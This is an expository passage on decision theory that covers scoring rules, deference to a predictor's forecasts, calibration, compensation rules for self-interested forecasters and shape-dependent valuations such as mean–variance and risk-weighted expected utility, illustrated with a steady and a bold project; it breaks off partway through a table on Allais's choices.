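# Expected utility under a predictor's beliefs, compared with preferences over the shape of outcome distributions

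## A decision maker who relies on a predictor

Decision theory studies how a person should choose when she is unsure what her actions will bring about. In the textbook case she has both the beliefs and the values, but in practice she must often combine her own values with someone else's probabilities. A patient knows what a year of good health is worth to her but relies on her surgeon for the odds of an operation. Similarly, a company's board knows how much it wants to earn but relies on an engineer to judge which plant is likely to earn it.

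The standard way for a decision maker to choose an action using a predictor's forecasts is to maximise expected utility. She assigns a number to every outcome, weights each number by its forecast probability, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total. Alternatively, she can consider each forecast distribution as a whole and give weight to its spread or its worst outcomes in their own right. The two methods can lead to different actions from the same forecasts. The choice of method also affects how she needs to pay the forecaster and what she needs to ask for.

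### The setting

The *decision maker* is the person or body that chooses the action and receives its outcome. The *predictor* is the better-informed party that forecasts outcomes or recommends an action. Economists and computer scientists who work on the problem mostly call the decision maker the "principal" and the predictor the "expert" or "agent". The possible actions and outcomes are finite in number, and exactly one outcome will occur. For each action the predictor has an *outcome distribution*, a list of the possible outcomes with the probability of each. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, arrange these distributions in a table with one row per action. In their example, a company must invest in solar or wind energy, and the forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of a profit and wind a two-fifths chance.

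A slightly more complex example has three possible outcomes. The steady project pays 50 for certain, while the bold project pays 100 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise.

| | Pays 0 | Pays 50 | Pays 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady project | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bold project | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

The decision maker sees only the outcome of the action she takes. If she picks the steady project, she collects 50 and never learns how the bold one would have gone. If she picks the bold project and gets nothing, she cannot say that the forecast was wrong, since it gave failure a 40 per cent chance. This limits how she can reward the predictor. A payment can depend on the forecast and on what happened after the chosen action, but Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Decision Scoring Rules* that it cannot depend on what would have happened after a different one.

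Researchers differ in how much they assume about the decision maker's preferences. Oesterheld and Conitzer give her a utility function and call a recommendation truthful if it maximizes her expected utility under the predictor's probabilities. Hudson (2024), writing with AI predictors in mind in *Joint Scoring Rules*, assumes much less, only that she can compare any two outcome distributions and that her preferences are transitive (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C). Chen and colleagues also start with a ranking of distributions and treat expected utility as one of many cases.

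### Valuations and linearity

A *valuation* is a rule that gives each outcome distribution a number, so that she can rank distributions by their numbers. Expected utility is the best-known valuation. Let p stand for a distribution that gives the outcomes o₁, …, oₙ the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and let u(o) be the utility of outcome o. Then

EU(p) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ).

Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, which means that the utilities stay fixed from one distribution to the next and each probability enters only as a multiplier. If payoffs count as utility, the steady project has an expected utility of 50 and the bold project has 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60, so she takes the bold one. Each extra percentage point in the chance of success adds 1 to the bold project's expected utility, whether the chance rises from 10 to 11 per cent or from 98 to 99. The projects tie when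 the chance is 50 per cent.

Linearity also fixes the value of a *mixture*. Suppose she tosses a fair coin, and takes the steady project on heads and the bold one on tails. Before the toss she faces a single distribution: 100 with probability 0.3, 50 with probability 0.5, and nothing with probability 0.2. Its expected utility is 30 + 25 + 0 = 55, exactly halfway between 50 and 60. In general, if she faces p with probability λ and q with probability 1 − λ,

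EU(λp + (1 − λ)q) = λEU(p) + (1 − λ)EU(q).

A mixture is different from a portfolio. If she could put half her money into each project, she would end up with 75 (probability 0.6) or 25 (probability 0.4), and neither amount is a possible result of the coin toss.

### Aversion to risk is not yet shape-dependence

Many people would refuse to give up a certain 50 for a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of nothing. They could still be maximising expected utility. Suppose the payoffs are sums of money and the utility of a sum is its square root. The steady project then has an expected utility of √50, or about 7.07, and the bold project has an expected utility of 0.6 × √100 = 6, so an expected-utility maximiser with this utility function picks the steady project.

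She is quite cautious. She would swap the bold project for a certain payment of 36, since √36 = 6, even though the project pays 60 on average. She would prefer the bold project to the steady one only if its chance of success rose above about 71 per cent. Her caution comes entirely from the curve of her utility function, in which the first 50 adds 7.07 to her utility and the second 50 adds only 2.93. Her valuation is still linear in the probabilities, so the coin toss between the two projects has a utility of 6.54, halfway between 6 and 7.07.

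Expected utility ranks options by their mean utility, which can give a different ranking from mean money. In this example, the bold project has the higher mean in money but the lower mean in utility. People sometimes object that expected utility "only looks at the mean", which is true only if they are referring to the mean of utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a method for assigning utilities that goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best has a utility of 1. The utility of a middle outcome is the chance of the best outcome, with the worst as the alternative, that the decision maker would find exactly as good as the middle outcome for certain. The square-root decision maker finds a certain 50 as good as a 71 per cent chance of 100, so 50 has a utility of 0.71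 for her. Someone whose utility is proportional to the payoff would answer 50 per cent.

The zero point and the unit of this scale are arbitrary. If she doubles every utility and adds 10, the expected utilities of the two projects go from 50 and 60 to 110 and 130, and her choice stays the same. Taking the square root of every utility keeps the outcomes in the same order but reverses her choice, so she can't calculate expected utilities from the order of the outcomes alone.

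Once payoffs are measured in utility, they already reflect this sort of caution, so a curved utility function can't explain any further caution. A decision maker who still chooses the steady project, with an expected utility of 50 against 60, must be giving weight to some feature of the whole distribution, such as its variance or the average of its worst half. A valuation is *shape-dependent* if its ranking can't be reproduced by assigning utilities to outcomes and averaging them. Under expected utility, an outcome of 0 with probability 0.4 contributes the same amount to the total regardless of the other possible outcomes, whereas under a shape-dependent valuation its contribution can depend on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this interaction as one of the main grounds for challenging the standard theory.

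An observer who sees only that she chose the steady project cannot tell whether she cares about the shape of the distribution, because a curved utility function over money explains that choice just as well. Evidence of shape-dependence has to come from several choices taken together. The gamble method also measures her utilities correctly only if she maximises expected utility. If she does not, her answer mixes how much she wants the 50 with how she feels about gambling, and her utilities have to come from another source. One candidate, described in the encyclopedia, is a construction without lotteries that Franz Alt published in 1936.

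### Paying for an honest forecast

The decision maker needs the predictor's real probabilities whichever valuation she has. The classical tool for getting them is a *scoring rule*, a payment that depends on the forecast and the outcome. Scoring rules come from meteorology. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to design a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, and John McCarthy with the first clear statement, in 1956, of the general condition for such a rule. Public forecasting tournaments use scoring rules today.

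The most obvious scoring rule, which scores a forecaster by the probability she gave to the outcome that occurs, can reward her for misreporting her beliefs. Eric Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), gives the example of a forecaster who believes that tomorrow will be sunny with probability 0.7, cloudy with probability 0.2 and rainy with probability 0.1. If she reports these probabilities, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54. If she reports that sunshine is certain, her expected score rises to 0.7.

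Brier's quadratic rule repairs this by subtracting a term that grows as the forecast becomes more confident. If q is the reported distribution and outcome i occurs, the score is

S(q, i) = 2qᵢ − (q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ²).

Take a predictor who believes that the bold project will succeed with probability 0.6. Suppose for now that the decision maker has already committed herself to that project, so the forecast has no influence on what she does. The predictor's prospects under four possible reports are these:

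| Reported chance of success | Score if it succeeds | Score if it fails | Expected score at a belief of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

Honesty does best, and a little algebra shows that it always will. If the predictor believes p and reports q, the expected score works out at

(p₁² + … + pₙ²) − [(p₁ − q₁)² + … + (pₙ − qₙ)²].

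The report does not affect the first part. The second part penalizes the distance between the report and the belief, and it is zero only when the two are the same.

A scoring rule is *proper* if an honest report maximises the predictor's expected payment, and *strictly proper* if only an honest report does. Chen and colleagues remark that a flat fee of $5 is a proper scoring rule, though it gives the predictor no reason to be accurate. The Brier rule is strictly proper, and it has several versions with the same incentive to be honest. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, subtract a further 1, so that a perfect forecast scores 0. In much of the recent statistical literature, the sign is reversed and the score is a penalty for the forecaster to minimise. The incentive does depend on the assumption that the predictor wants only to maximise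 the expected payment, with no aversion to risk and no stake in the project. Chen and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume no risk aversion where the reward is fairly small.

Under the Brier rule, an honest predictor expects to earn the first part of the formula above, G(p) = p₁² + … + pₙ². This is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 for the bold project and 1 for the steady project, whose outcome is certain. An honest predictor therefore expects to earn more when the outcome is easier to foresee, which causes serious problems once the forecast influences the decision.

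The function G is *convex*, meaning that its value at a mixture of two beliefs is never higher than the same mixture of its values at those beliefs. Suppose the predictor will learn tomorrow whether the bold project's chance of success is 0.2 or 0.8, and thinks the two equally likely. A predictor who waits for the news expects 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68 in either case, while one who must report today has an overall belief of 0.5 and expects only 0.50. Waiting cannot make the predictor worse off, because any report available today will still be available tomorrow.

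Every proper scoring rule has this property, and Chen and Waggoner (2017) give a short proof in *Informational Substitutes*. For a fixed report, the expected score is a weighted average of the possible scores, so it is a straight line when plotted against the belief. For example, a report of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.28 + 0.4p when the chance of success is p, and a report of 0.5 has an expected score of 0.5 whatever p is. Each possible report has its own line. Under a proper rule, an honest report gives the highest expected score at the predictor's belief, so her expected score follows the upper edge of these lines, which can only bend upwards.

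The argument also works in reverse, which gives a way to build scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, apart from some technical conditions, the strictly proper rules are exactly those derived from a strictly convex function. The score is the height, at the outcome that occurs, of the function's tangent at the reported probability. For the Brier rule with two outcomes and a report of 0.6, the curve has height 0.52 and slope 0.4. The tangent therefore reaches 0.68 at certain success and 0.28 at certain failure, which are the two scores in the table.

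### Convex valuations

The decision maker's own valuation may have the same property. A valuation V is convex if a random mixture of two distributions is worth no more to her than the same weighted average of their values:

V(λp + (1 − λ)q) ≤ λV(p) + (1 − λ)V(q).

Expected utility meets this condition with equality, so it is convex but not strictly convex. The inequality is strict for a planner who cares only about knowing what will happen, and who values a distribution by the sum of its squared probabilities. This planner values the steady project at 1 and the bold project at 0.52, which average 0.76. The planner values the coin toss between them, with its probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, at only 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.38.

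No assignment of utilities can reproduce the planner's ranking, because expected utility always ranks a mixture between the two distributions it combines, and the planner ranks this one below both. The planner's ranking therefore violates independence, the axiom that mixing two distributions with the same third one, in the same proportion, never reverses their ranking. Under a convex valuation, the better of two actions is always at least as good as any mixture of them, so choosing by coin toss never helps. If someone strictly prefers the coin toss to either project, no convex valuation can represent their preferences.

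Convexity and shape-dependence are still separate properties. If she squares her expected utilities, the steady project gets 2,500, the bold project 3,600 and the coin toss 3,025. The average of the first two is 3,050, more than 3,025, so the new valuation is strictly convex along this mixture. But it ranks every distribution of these payoffs as expected utility did, so she will make the same choices. Shape-dependence is a property of the ranking, so rescaling the numbers in a way that preserves the ranking cannot create it.

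Expected utility and preferences over the shape of a distribution can lead to the same choices when there are only two possible outcomes. In the solar and wind example, the only outcomes are profit and loss, so the chance of a profit fully describes each distribution. Anyone who always prefers a higher chance of profit will rank the two investments as an expected-utility maximiser does. With three possible outcomes, such as 0, 50 and 100, two sensible people can read the same accurate forecast, agree on the utility of every outcome, and still choose different projects. This raises the questions of which valuation is the most plausible model of the decision maker, and how a different one would change her dealings with the predictor and the action she takes.

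## Deciding whose probabilities to use

The decision maker usually has probabilities of her own. Suppose she gives the bold project a 30 per cent chance of success, because about three in ten projects of its kind succeed. Its expected utility is then 30, so she would choose the steady project, which has a certain utility of 50. The predictor, who has studied the plans, puts the bold project's chance of success at 60 per cent.

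To maximise expected utility under the predictor's beliefs, she combines her own utilities with the predictor's probabilities and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Here that is the bold project, with an expected utility of 60. The calculation doesn't use the predictor's preferences. If the predictor reasons well and knows everything she knows and more, she would have chosen the same action herself with the predictor's information.

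She might prefer to split the difference. The average of 30 and 60 per cent is 45 per cent, which favours the steady project. This looks prudent, but it can make the advice worthless. Suppose that before the forecast arrives she expects it to be 60 per cent with probability ¼ and 20 per cent with probability ¾, and that either forecast would deserve to be taken at face value. (The two average out at 30 per cent, her own figure.)

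| Probabilities she uses | After a forecast of 0.6 | After a forecast of 0.2 | Expected utility beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own | Steady | Steady | 50 |
| The average | Steady | Steady | 50 |
| The predictor's | Bold | Steady | 52.5 |

If she averages, no forecast she expects to hear will change her choice. Her 30 per cent reflected her ignorance of the plans, so she has no reason to give it weight once the forecast has removed that ignorance.

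Averaging also goes wrong when the two of them have separate evidence. Suppose both start at even odds, and each finds an independent piece of evidence that raises the chance of success to 60 per cent. Each piece multiplies the odds by 1.5, so together they raise the odds to 2.25 to 1, or 69 per cent, but the average is still 60 per cent. Bradley's *Learning from Others* compares averaging with Bayesian conditioning, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, in cases where one person should defer fully or partly to another. It concludes that the two are compatible only in trivial circumstances. In *A Pragmatic Argument against Equal Weighting*, Nissan-Rozen and Spectre argue that if a man gives a colleague's opinion at least as much weight as his own, he should accept a sure payment to let that colleague, who is rational and on his side, decide whether he takes a favourable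 bet. They show that averaging cannot satisfy this condition.

### When to let the predictor decide

Under *Reflection*, the simplest principle of deference, a decision maker adopts the predictor's probabilities when she learns them. She can then never expect to lose by following the predictor. After each possible forecast, the recommended action has the highest expected utility by the probabilities she now shares, so its expected utility is at least as high as that of any action she might have chosen in advance. Since this is true after every forecast, it is also true on average across them.

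Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) argue in *Deference Done Better* that Reflection demands too much. A good predictor may be *modest*, meaning that it is unsure how good its own judgement is. Anyone who learns exactly what a modest predictor thinks has learned something the predictor was unsure of, and so should not simply copy its probabilities. They propose instead that deferring to someone means preferring that person's decisions to one's own, as if granting a power of attorney.

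Their condition, which they call *Value*, goes as follows. An option yields a definite utility in each possible state of the world, and a menu is a finite set of options. In each state the predictor has certain probabilities and recommends an option with the highest expected utility by those probabilities. Let S be the policy of always taking the recommended option, and let E stand for expected utility by the decision maker's own probabilities. She values the predictor if, for every menu, every such policy S and every option O on the menu,

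E(S) ≥ E(O).

Dorst and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a condition on her beliefs, *Total Trust*. For every numerical quantity X and every threshold t,

E(X | the predictor's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t.

So if she learns only that the predictor expects a project to pay at least 60, she must also expect it to pay at least 60.

The proof that Value fails whenever Total Trust fails is short, though the converse takes more work. Suppose Total Trust fails because she expects the project to pay only 45 when the predictor expects it to pay 60 or more. If she has to choose between the project and a sure payment just under 60, the predictor will recommend the project exactly when its estimate is at least 60. In those cases she expects only 45 from the project, so she would do better to take the sure payment every time. Value therefore fails too.

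A two-state example illustrates the condition. The bold project would succeed in one state and fail in the other, and the decision maker thinks the two states are equally likely. Based on her own beliefs, she expects 50 from either project. The probabilities in the table come from two of the paper's examples, applied here to the projects.

| | Chance of success it forecasts if the project would succeed | Chance of success it forecasts if the project would fail | Her expected utility from following it |
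|---|---|---|---|
| Good predictor | 0.9 | 0.2 | 75 |
| Perverse predictor | 0.2 | 0.8 | 25 |

If she follows the good predictor, she chooses the bold project when it will pay 100 and the steady one otherwise, for an average of 75. If she follows the perverse predictor, she chooses the steady project when the bold one would have paid 100, and the bold one when it pays nothing. A popular revision of Reflection has her adopt the probabilities the predictor would have after learning what its own probabilities were. Both predictors pass that test, but only the good one passes Value.

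With these payoffs, the decision maker can't do better than follow the good predictor's advice, but with other payoffs she could. The predictor forecasts 0.9 only when the bold project will succeed, so a forecast of 0.9 should make her certain of success. If the steady project paid 95, the predictor would recommend it after that forecast, because the bold project's expected payoff under the forecast is only 90. She should instead take the bold project, which will pay 100. Value compares following the predictor with ignoring it, but a decision maker who understands how the forecasts come about can also treat them as evidence and draw her own conclusions.

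Dorst and colleagues found a case with three states in which a person trusts an expert about the probability of every event, even conditional on other events, but still should not let the expert decide for her. She gives the states probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, and a bet pays 29, −3 and −13 in them respectively. By her probabilities, the bet loses 0.26 on average. But it has a positive expected value under every opinion she thinks the expert might hold, so the expert will certainly tell her to take it.

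The same gap appears in measures of accuracy. Value holds exactly when she expects the predictor's estimates of every quantity to be more accurate than her own under every one of a broad class of measures that reward honesty. Expecting the predictor to get a better Brier score on every event is not enough for even the weaker kind of trust. A reputation for good Brier scores is therefore a weaker reason to hand over a decision than it seems.

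The theorem assumes that the predictor makes recommendations by expected utility and that the decision maker uses expected utility to judge, in advance, the policy of following them. If she cares about the spread of the distribution or its worst half, she can still adopt the predictor's probabilities and apply her own valuation to them, but the theorem no longer guarantees that this is better than ignoring the forecast. Under some valuations, even free and accurate information can look harmful in advance.

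The theorem also concerns deference on all questions at once, and hardly anyone deserves that much deference. Dorst and colleagues point out that people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out old bananas. They define Value for a single question by considering only decisions whose results depend on its answer. They prove that Value still implies Total Trust under this restriction, and they conjecture that the converse also holds. For the two projects, she needs to trust the predictor only about how each would turn out.

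### Evidence that only the decision maker has

The predictor may know more than she does overall but lack a fact that she has. Suppose she has heard in confidence whether the bold project's main supplier is close to bankruptcy. The predictor assigns a probability of 0.75 to the supplier being sound. It gives the project a 72 per cent chance of success if the supplier is sound and a 24 per cent chance if not, and its forecast of 60 per cent is the weighted average (0.54 + 0.06). If she knows that the supplier is failing, the bold project is worth 24 to her, and following the forecast leaves her 26 worse off in expectation.

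The predictor may be missing evidence if a recommendation looks wrong to the decision-maker because of something the predictor never mentioned, such as a fact about a supplier. She can't easily correct the forecast herself, since judging how much that fact matters is the predictor's job. The right kind of deference here is what the philosopher Adam Elga calls treating an adviser as a guru, which means believing what she expects the predictor would believe if it had her extra evidence.

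Oesterheld and Conitzer build this into their model. The decision maker privately observes one of a finite list of facts, and the predictor submits a recommendation for each. In the example, the report would be "bold if the supplier is sound, steady if it is failing", along with the probability of each fact and a forecast for each recommended action. She then reads the recommendation for the fact she observed. She does not need to know how likely the facts were or what they imply. She can also keep her observation private until she pays the predictor, when she may have to reveal it because the payment may depend on it. The method requires someone to have thought of the fact beforehand. If it is not on the list, she can tell the predictor and ask for a new forecast.

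### An overconfident predictor

A scoring rule gives a predictor a reason to report its beliefs honestly, but those beliefs may still be systematically wrong, or badly *calibrated*. A predictor is calibrated if events to which it gives a 60 per cent chance happen about 60 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. An overconfident predictor's forecasts are further from the base rate than the results justify. Wu (2025), in a doctoral thesis on scoring rules and the trustworthiness of AI, lists calibration among the things that recent research has found AI systems lack.

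Suppose the predictor has made 400 forecasts about bold projects like this one.

| Forecast chance of success | Number of projects | Successes | Expected utility by the forecast | Expected utility by the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100 | 45 | 60 | 45 |
| 0.2 | 300 | 75 | 20 | 25 |

Overall, 120 of the 400 projects succeeded, a base rate of 30 per cent. The predictor's forecasts distinguish better projects from worse ones, but they exaggerate the difference by a factor of two. If she takes a forecast of 0.6 at face value, the bold project is worth 60 and is the right choice. Based on the record, it is worth only 45, so she should take the steady project, and following the forecast lowers her expected value by 5. Total Trust also fails, because she should expect only 45 when the predictor's estimate is at least 60.

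The remedy is to recalibrate by replacing each forecast with the past success rate of projects given that forecast. If the predictor exaggerates to the same degree throughout, she should halve each forecast's distance from 30 per cent, and so take the bold project only when the original forecast is above 70 per cent. The forecasts are still useful because they can change her choice. If the steady project paid 40, for example, she should take the bold one after a forecast of 60 per cent (worth 45) but not after a forecast of 20 per cent (worth 25).

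The corrected figure of 45 per cent matches the one she got earlier by averaging the forecast with her own prior. Averaging gives the right answer here only because the record happens to support equal weights. If the predictor had been calibrated, the same average would have led her to reject the better project.

Underconfidence does less harm than overconfidence. The good predictor in the two-state example forecast 0.9 when success was certain and 0.2 when failure was certain, and she still gained by following it. Total Trust allows such underconfidence because it requires her estimate to be at least as high as the predictor's when the predictor's is high.

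Recalibration needs a long record of similar cases. With 100 projects, a success rate of 45 per cent has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a true rate of 60 per cent is unlikely. With 10 projects, the standard error is about 16 points, so she could not tell overconfidence from bad luck. Her record will also be lopsided, because she sees only the outcomes of the actions she takes. If she turns down every bold project with a forecast of 0.2, she will never learn how those would have gone.

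### A predictor with a stake in the decision

The predictor may also care which action the decision maker takes. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who must hold a ceremony either in the park or in a private banquet hall. She asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain, and will book the hall if that chance is above some threshold. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner, and so has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

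In Boutilier's model, the decision maker eventually learns the weather wherever she holds the ceremony. To apply the model to the two projects, suppose that the bold project succeeds if and only if demand is high, and that she will see the demand whichever project she picks. She pays the predictor the Brier score in thousands of dollars. The predictor thinks the probability of high demand is 0.45, and will collect a $200 commission from a contractor if she chooses the bold project.

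An honest report earns the predictor an expected $505 and leads her to choose the steady project. A dishonest report of 0.51 lowers the expected score by about $7, to $498, but leads her to choose the bold project, which earns the predictor the $200. The predictor gains by reporting just over 0.5 whenever its real belief is between about 0.18 and 0.5. At the bottom of that range, she gives up a certain 50 for a project worth 18. She would see forecasts just past the point where she changes her mind, always in the direction that suits the predictor.

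Boutilier's remedy is a *compensation rule*. If r is the report, x is what happens and d is the decision she takes, the payment is

C(r, x) = S(r, x) − b(d, x),

where S is a proper scoring rule and b is the predictor's private benefit from the decision. The predictor collects b from the decision and loses it from the payment, which leaves only the score, so honesty is the best policy. In the example she deducts $200 whenever she chooses the bold project. Boutilier proves that every compensation rule under which honesty is optimal has this form. She does not have to reveal in advance how she will decide, as long as the predictor can later check what she did. The argument makes no use of how she ranks the projects either, so the deduction works just as well if she has a shape-dependent valuation.

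A predictor who is free to refuse may need more than this. If the commission is $800 and the predictor expects the decision maker to choose the bold project without advice, staying silent is worth $800 to the predictor and an honest forecast only $505. Adding $300 to every payment would make taking part worthwhile whatever the predictor believes. Boutilier concludes that the decision maker should look for a predictor whose interests match hers or whose stake is small compared with her own, unless she can require the forecast, as a manager can require one from an employee.

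The rule also depends on her knowing the stake. If she knows each of the predictor's benefits only to within a range of width δ, she cannot guarantee honesty, but the predictor gains at most 2δ from lying. Suppose the commission is between $150 and $250 and she deducts $200. The predictor can then gain at most $50 by changing her decision, and will misreport only if the true belief is within about 16 percentage points of the threshold. Her worst loss falls from about 32 to about 16. Misreports do limited damage because they happen near the threshold, where the two projects are almost equally good. If she multiplies the score by ten, misreports happen only within 5 points of the threshold, and her worst loss falls to 5. Boutilier suggests getting this protection more cheaply by making the score penalize errors sharply only near the threshold, where a misreport can change her decision.

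These bounds assume that she maximises expected utility, since they rely on each action's value being linear in the probabilities. The scheme also assumes that she will see the demand whichever project she takes. If she sees only the outcome of the project she takes, the score itself can give the predictor a reason to favour one project, even after the commission is deducted.

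## Working out which valuation the decision maker has

Even if the decision maker trusts the forecast that the bold project has a 60 per cent chance of success, she still needs a rule for ranking the projects. Expected utility ranks the bold project higher, by 60 to 50. Several well-known alternatives put the steady one ahead by a wide margin, even though the payoffs are already measured in utility. To recommend the right project, an adviser has to find out which rule she follows, mostly from her choices.

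### Three shape-dependent valuations

A *mean–variance valuation* subtracts a penalty for spread from the mean. If X is the payoff of an action with the outcome distribution p, then

MV(p) = E(X) − c · Var(X).

The variance, Var(X), is the average squared distance from the mean, and the constant c, here 0.01, sets how much she dislikes variance. The steady project has no variance, so its value is 50. The bold project's outcome is 40 above its mean of 60 with probability 0.6 and 60 below it with probability 0.4. Its variance is 0.6 × 1,600 + 0.4 × 3,600 = 2,400, so its value is 60 − 0.01 × 2,400 = 36.

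Harry Markowitz based his theory of portfolio choice on this trade-off in 1952, and investment managers still use it. Maurice Allais proposed something similar for utilities a year later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), he added to expected utility a term that depends on the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) and on skewness (how lopsided the distribution is). Variance on its own penalises good surprises as heavily as bad ones, which can lead to odd choices. For example, a free ticket with a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 has a mean of 10 and a variance of 9,900, so this decision maker would value it at −89 and turn it down.

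*Expected shortfall* is the average outcome in the worst given fraction of cases. If α is the fraction and Q(t) is the outcome that lies a fraction t of the way up from the worst case to the best,

ES(p) = (1/α) ∫₀^α Q(t) dt.

With α at one half, the steady project scores 50. The worst half of the bold project's cases comprises the 40 per cent in which it fails and another 10 per cent in which it succeeds, so it scores (0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 100)/0.5 = 20. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, has banks measure trading risk by expected shortfall in the worst 2.5 per cent of cases. That measure suits a regulator who worries about insolvency, but it is a strange way to choose between projects, because someone who looks only at the worst half would give up nothing to improve the better half.

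*Risk-weighted expected utility* starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, with a weight that depends on how likely she is to get it. Put the utilities in order from worst to best, u₁ to uₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of doing at least as well as outcome i. Then

REU(p) = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁),

where the *risk function* r rises from 0 to 1. If r(P) = P, this is expected utility. The example uses r(P) = P², so the bold project scores 0 + 0.36 × 100 = 36 and the steady one 50. She does not doubt the forecast. She accepts that she will gain the 100 in 60 per cent of cases, but she cares less about gains that she gets only in the better cases.

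The philosopher Lara Buchak defended risk-weighted expected utility as rational in 2013, building on a theory that the economist John Quiggin published in 1982. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy motivates it with the example of two coffee drinkers who would both rather have one cup for certain than toss a coin for two cups or none. One can't tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy a second cup as much as the first, but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. Under expected utility, both must have the same curved utility function, whereas risk-weighted expected utility can represent the second drinker's caution with the risk function.

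| Valuation | Steady project | Bold project | Chance of success at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 50 | 60 | 50% |
| Mean–variance | 50 | 36 | 71% |
| Expected shortfall | 50 | 20 | 75% |
| Risk-weighted expected utility | 50 | 36 | 71% |

Both scores are 36 because the two valuations are equal for any project that pays 100 or nothing. The mean–variance value with this constant is 100P − 100P(1 − P) = 100P², which is also the risk-weighted value. The two valuations can differ only when there is a third outcome.

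### The mixture test

The coin toss between the two projects can pay 100, 50 or nothing, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The mixture test compares the value of this toss with the average of the two projects' values.

| Valuation | Value of the toss | Average of the two projects |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 55 | 55 |
| Mean–variance | 55 − 12.25 = 42.75 | 43 |
| Expected shortfall | (0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 50)/0.5 = 30 | 35 |
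| Risk-weighted expected utility | 0.64 × 50 + 0.09 × 50 = 36.5 | 43 |

All three shape-dependent valuations give the toss a value below the average, as a convex valuation should. One toss can't prove convexity for every pair of distributions, but a short argument proves it for each valuation.

The mean is the number t that minimises the average squared distance E[(X − t)²], and the variance is that minimum. MV(p) is therefore the largest value, over all t, of E[X − c(X − t)²]. For any fixed t, this is an expected utility with utility function x − c(x − t)², so it is a straight line in the probabilities. The largest of several straight lines can only bend upwards, as with the scoring rules earlier. Expected shortfall is also a largest value over all t, in this case of E[t − max(t − X, 0)/α]. For the bold project, t = 100 gives 100 − 40/0.5 = 20. With both measures, the decision maker acts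 as if she chose a new t for each distribution, and so the utility function that values that distribution most highly.

Suppose a coin toss decides between the two projects. The chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome is then the average of the chances under the two projects. Risk-weighted expected utility with a squared risk function squares these chances. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so the toss can't be worth more than the average of the two projects' values. The same holds for any convex risk function.

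An optimist, who cares more about gains in the better cases, fails the test. Suppose r(P) = √P and the bold project is replaced with a long shot that pays 100 with probability 0.25. The long shot's value is √0.25 × 100 = 50, the same as the steady project's. A toss between the two gives at least 50 with probability 0.625 and 100 with probability 0.125, so it is worth 0.791 × 50 + 0.354 × 50 = 57.2. She strictly prefers the toss to two equally good options, which no convex valuation allows. Convexity will matter when she pays the predictor, because it determines which payments can work.

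Tossing a coin between equally good options also helps an observer who knows only the sums of money at stake. Consider three people who say that the projects tie when the bold one has a 71 per cent chance of success. The first maximises expected utility with a square-root utility function, the second has the mean–variance valuation and the third has the risk-weighted one. All three would make the same choice between the two projects at every chance of success. But the first would value a coin toss between the tied projects at 50 for certain, the second at 48.9 and the third at 42.7. Anyone who maximises expected utility would value the toss at 50, whatever their utility function, so a clear and repeatable gap is evidence that the decision maker cares about shape.

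### Allais's choices

The most famous evidence against expected utility as a description of how people choose comes from two choices that Allais published in 1953, the first between A and B and the second between C and D.

| Lottery | Chance of $0 | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 |
| D | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |

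Most people, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, prefer A to B and D to C. Each preference seems sensible, but no utility function can produce both. If A has a higher expected utility than B, then

u($1m) > 0.89u($1m) + 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0),

and subtracting 0.89u($1m) from both sides gives

0.11u($1m) > 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0).

If D has a higher expected utility than C, then

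0.10u($5m) + 0.90u($0) > 0.11u($1m) + 0.89u($0),

and subtracting 0.89u($0) from both sides gives

0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0) > 0.11u($1m),

which contradicts the previous result. The proof makes no assumption about how much she values money, so her aversion to risk can't rescue expected utility here.

A and B both contain an 89 per cent chance of $1 million. Replacing it in both with an 89 per cent chance of nothing turns A into C and B into D, so the two choices differ only in the part that each pair shares. Under independence, that part should not affect which option someone prefers.

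To see which valuations do fit, let $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 50 and 100. In utility terms, A is then the same as the steady project.

| Valuation | A | B | C | D | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 50 | 54.5 | 5.5 | 10 | B and D |
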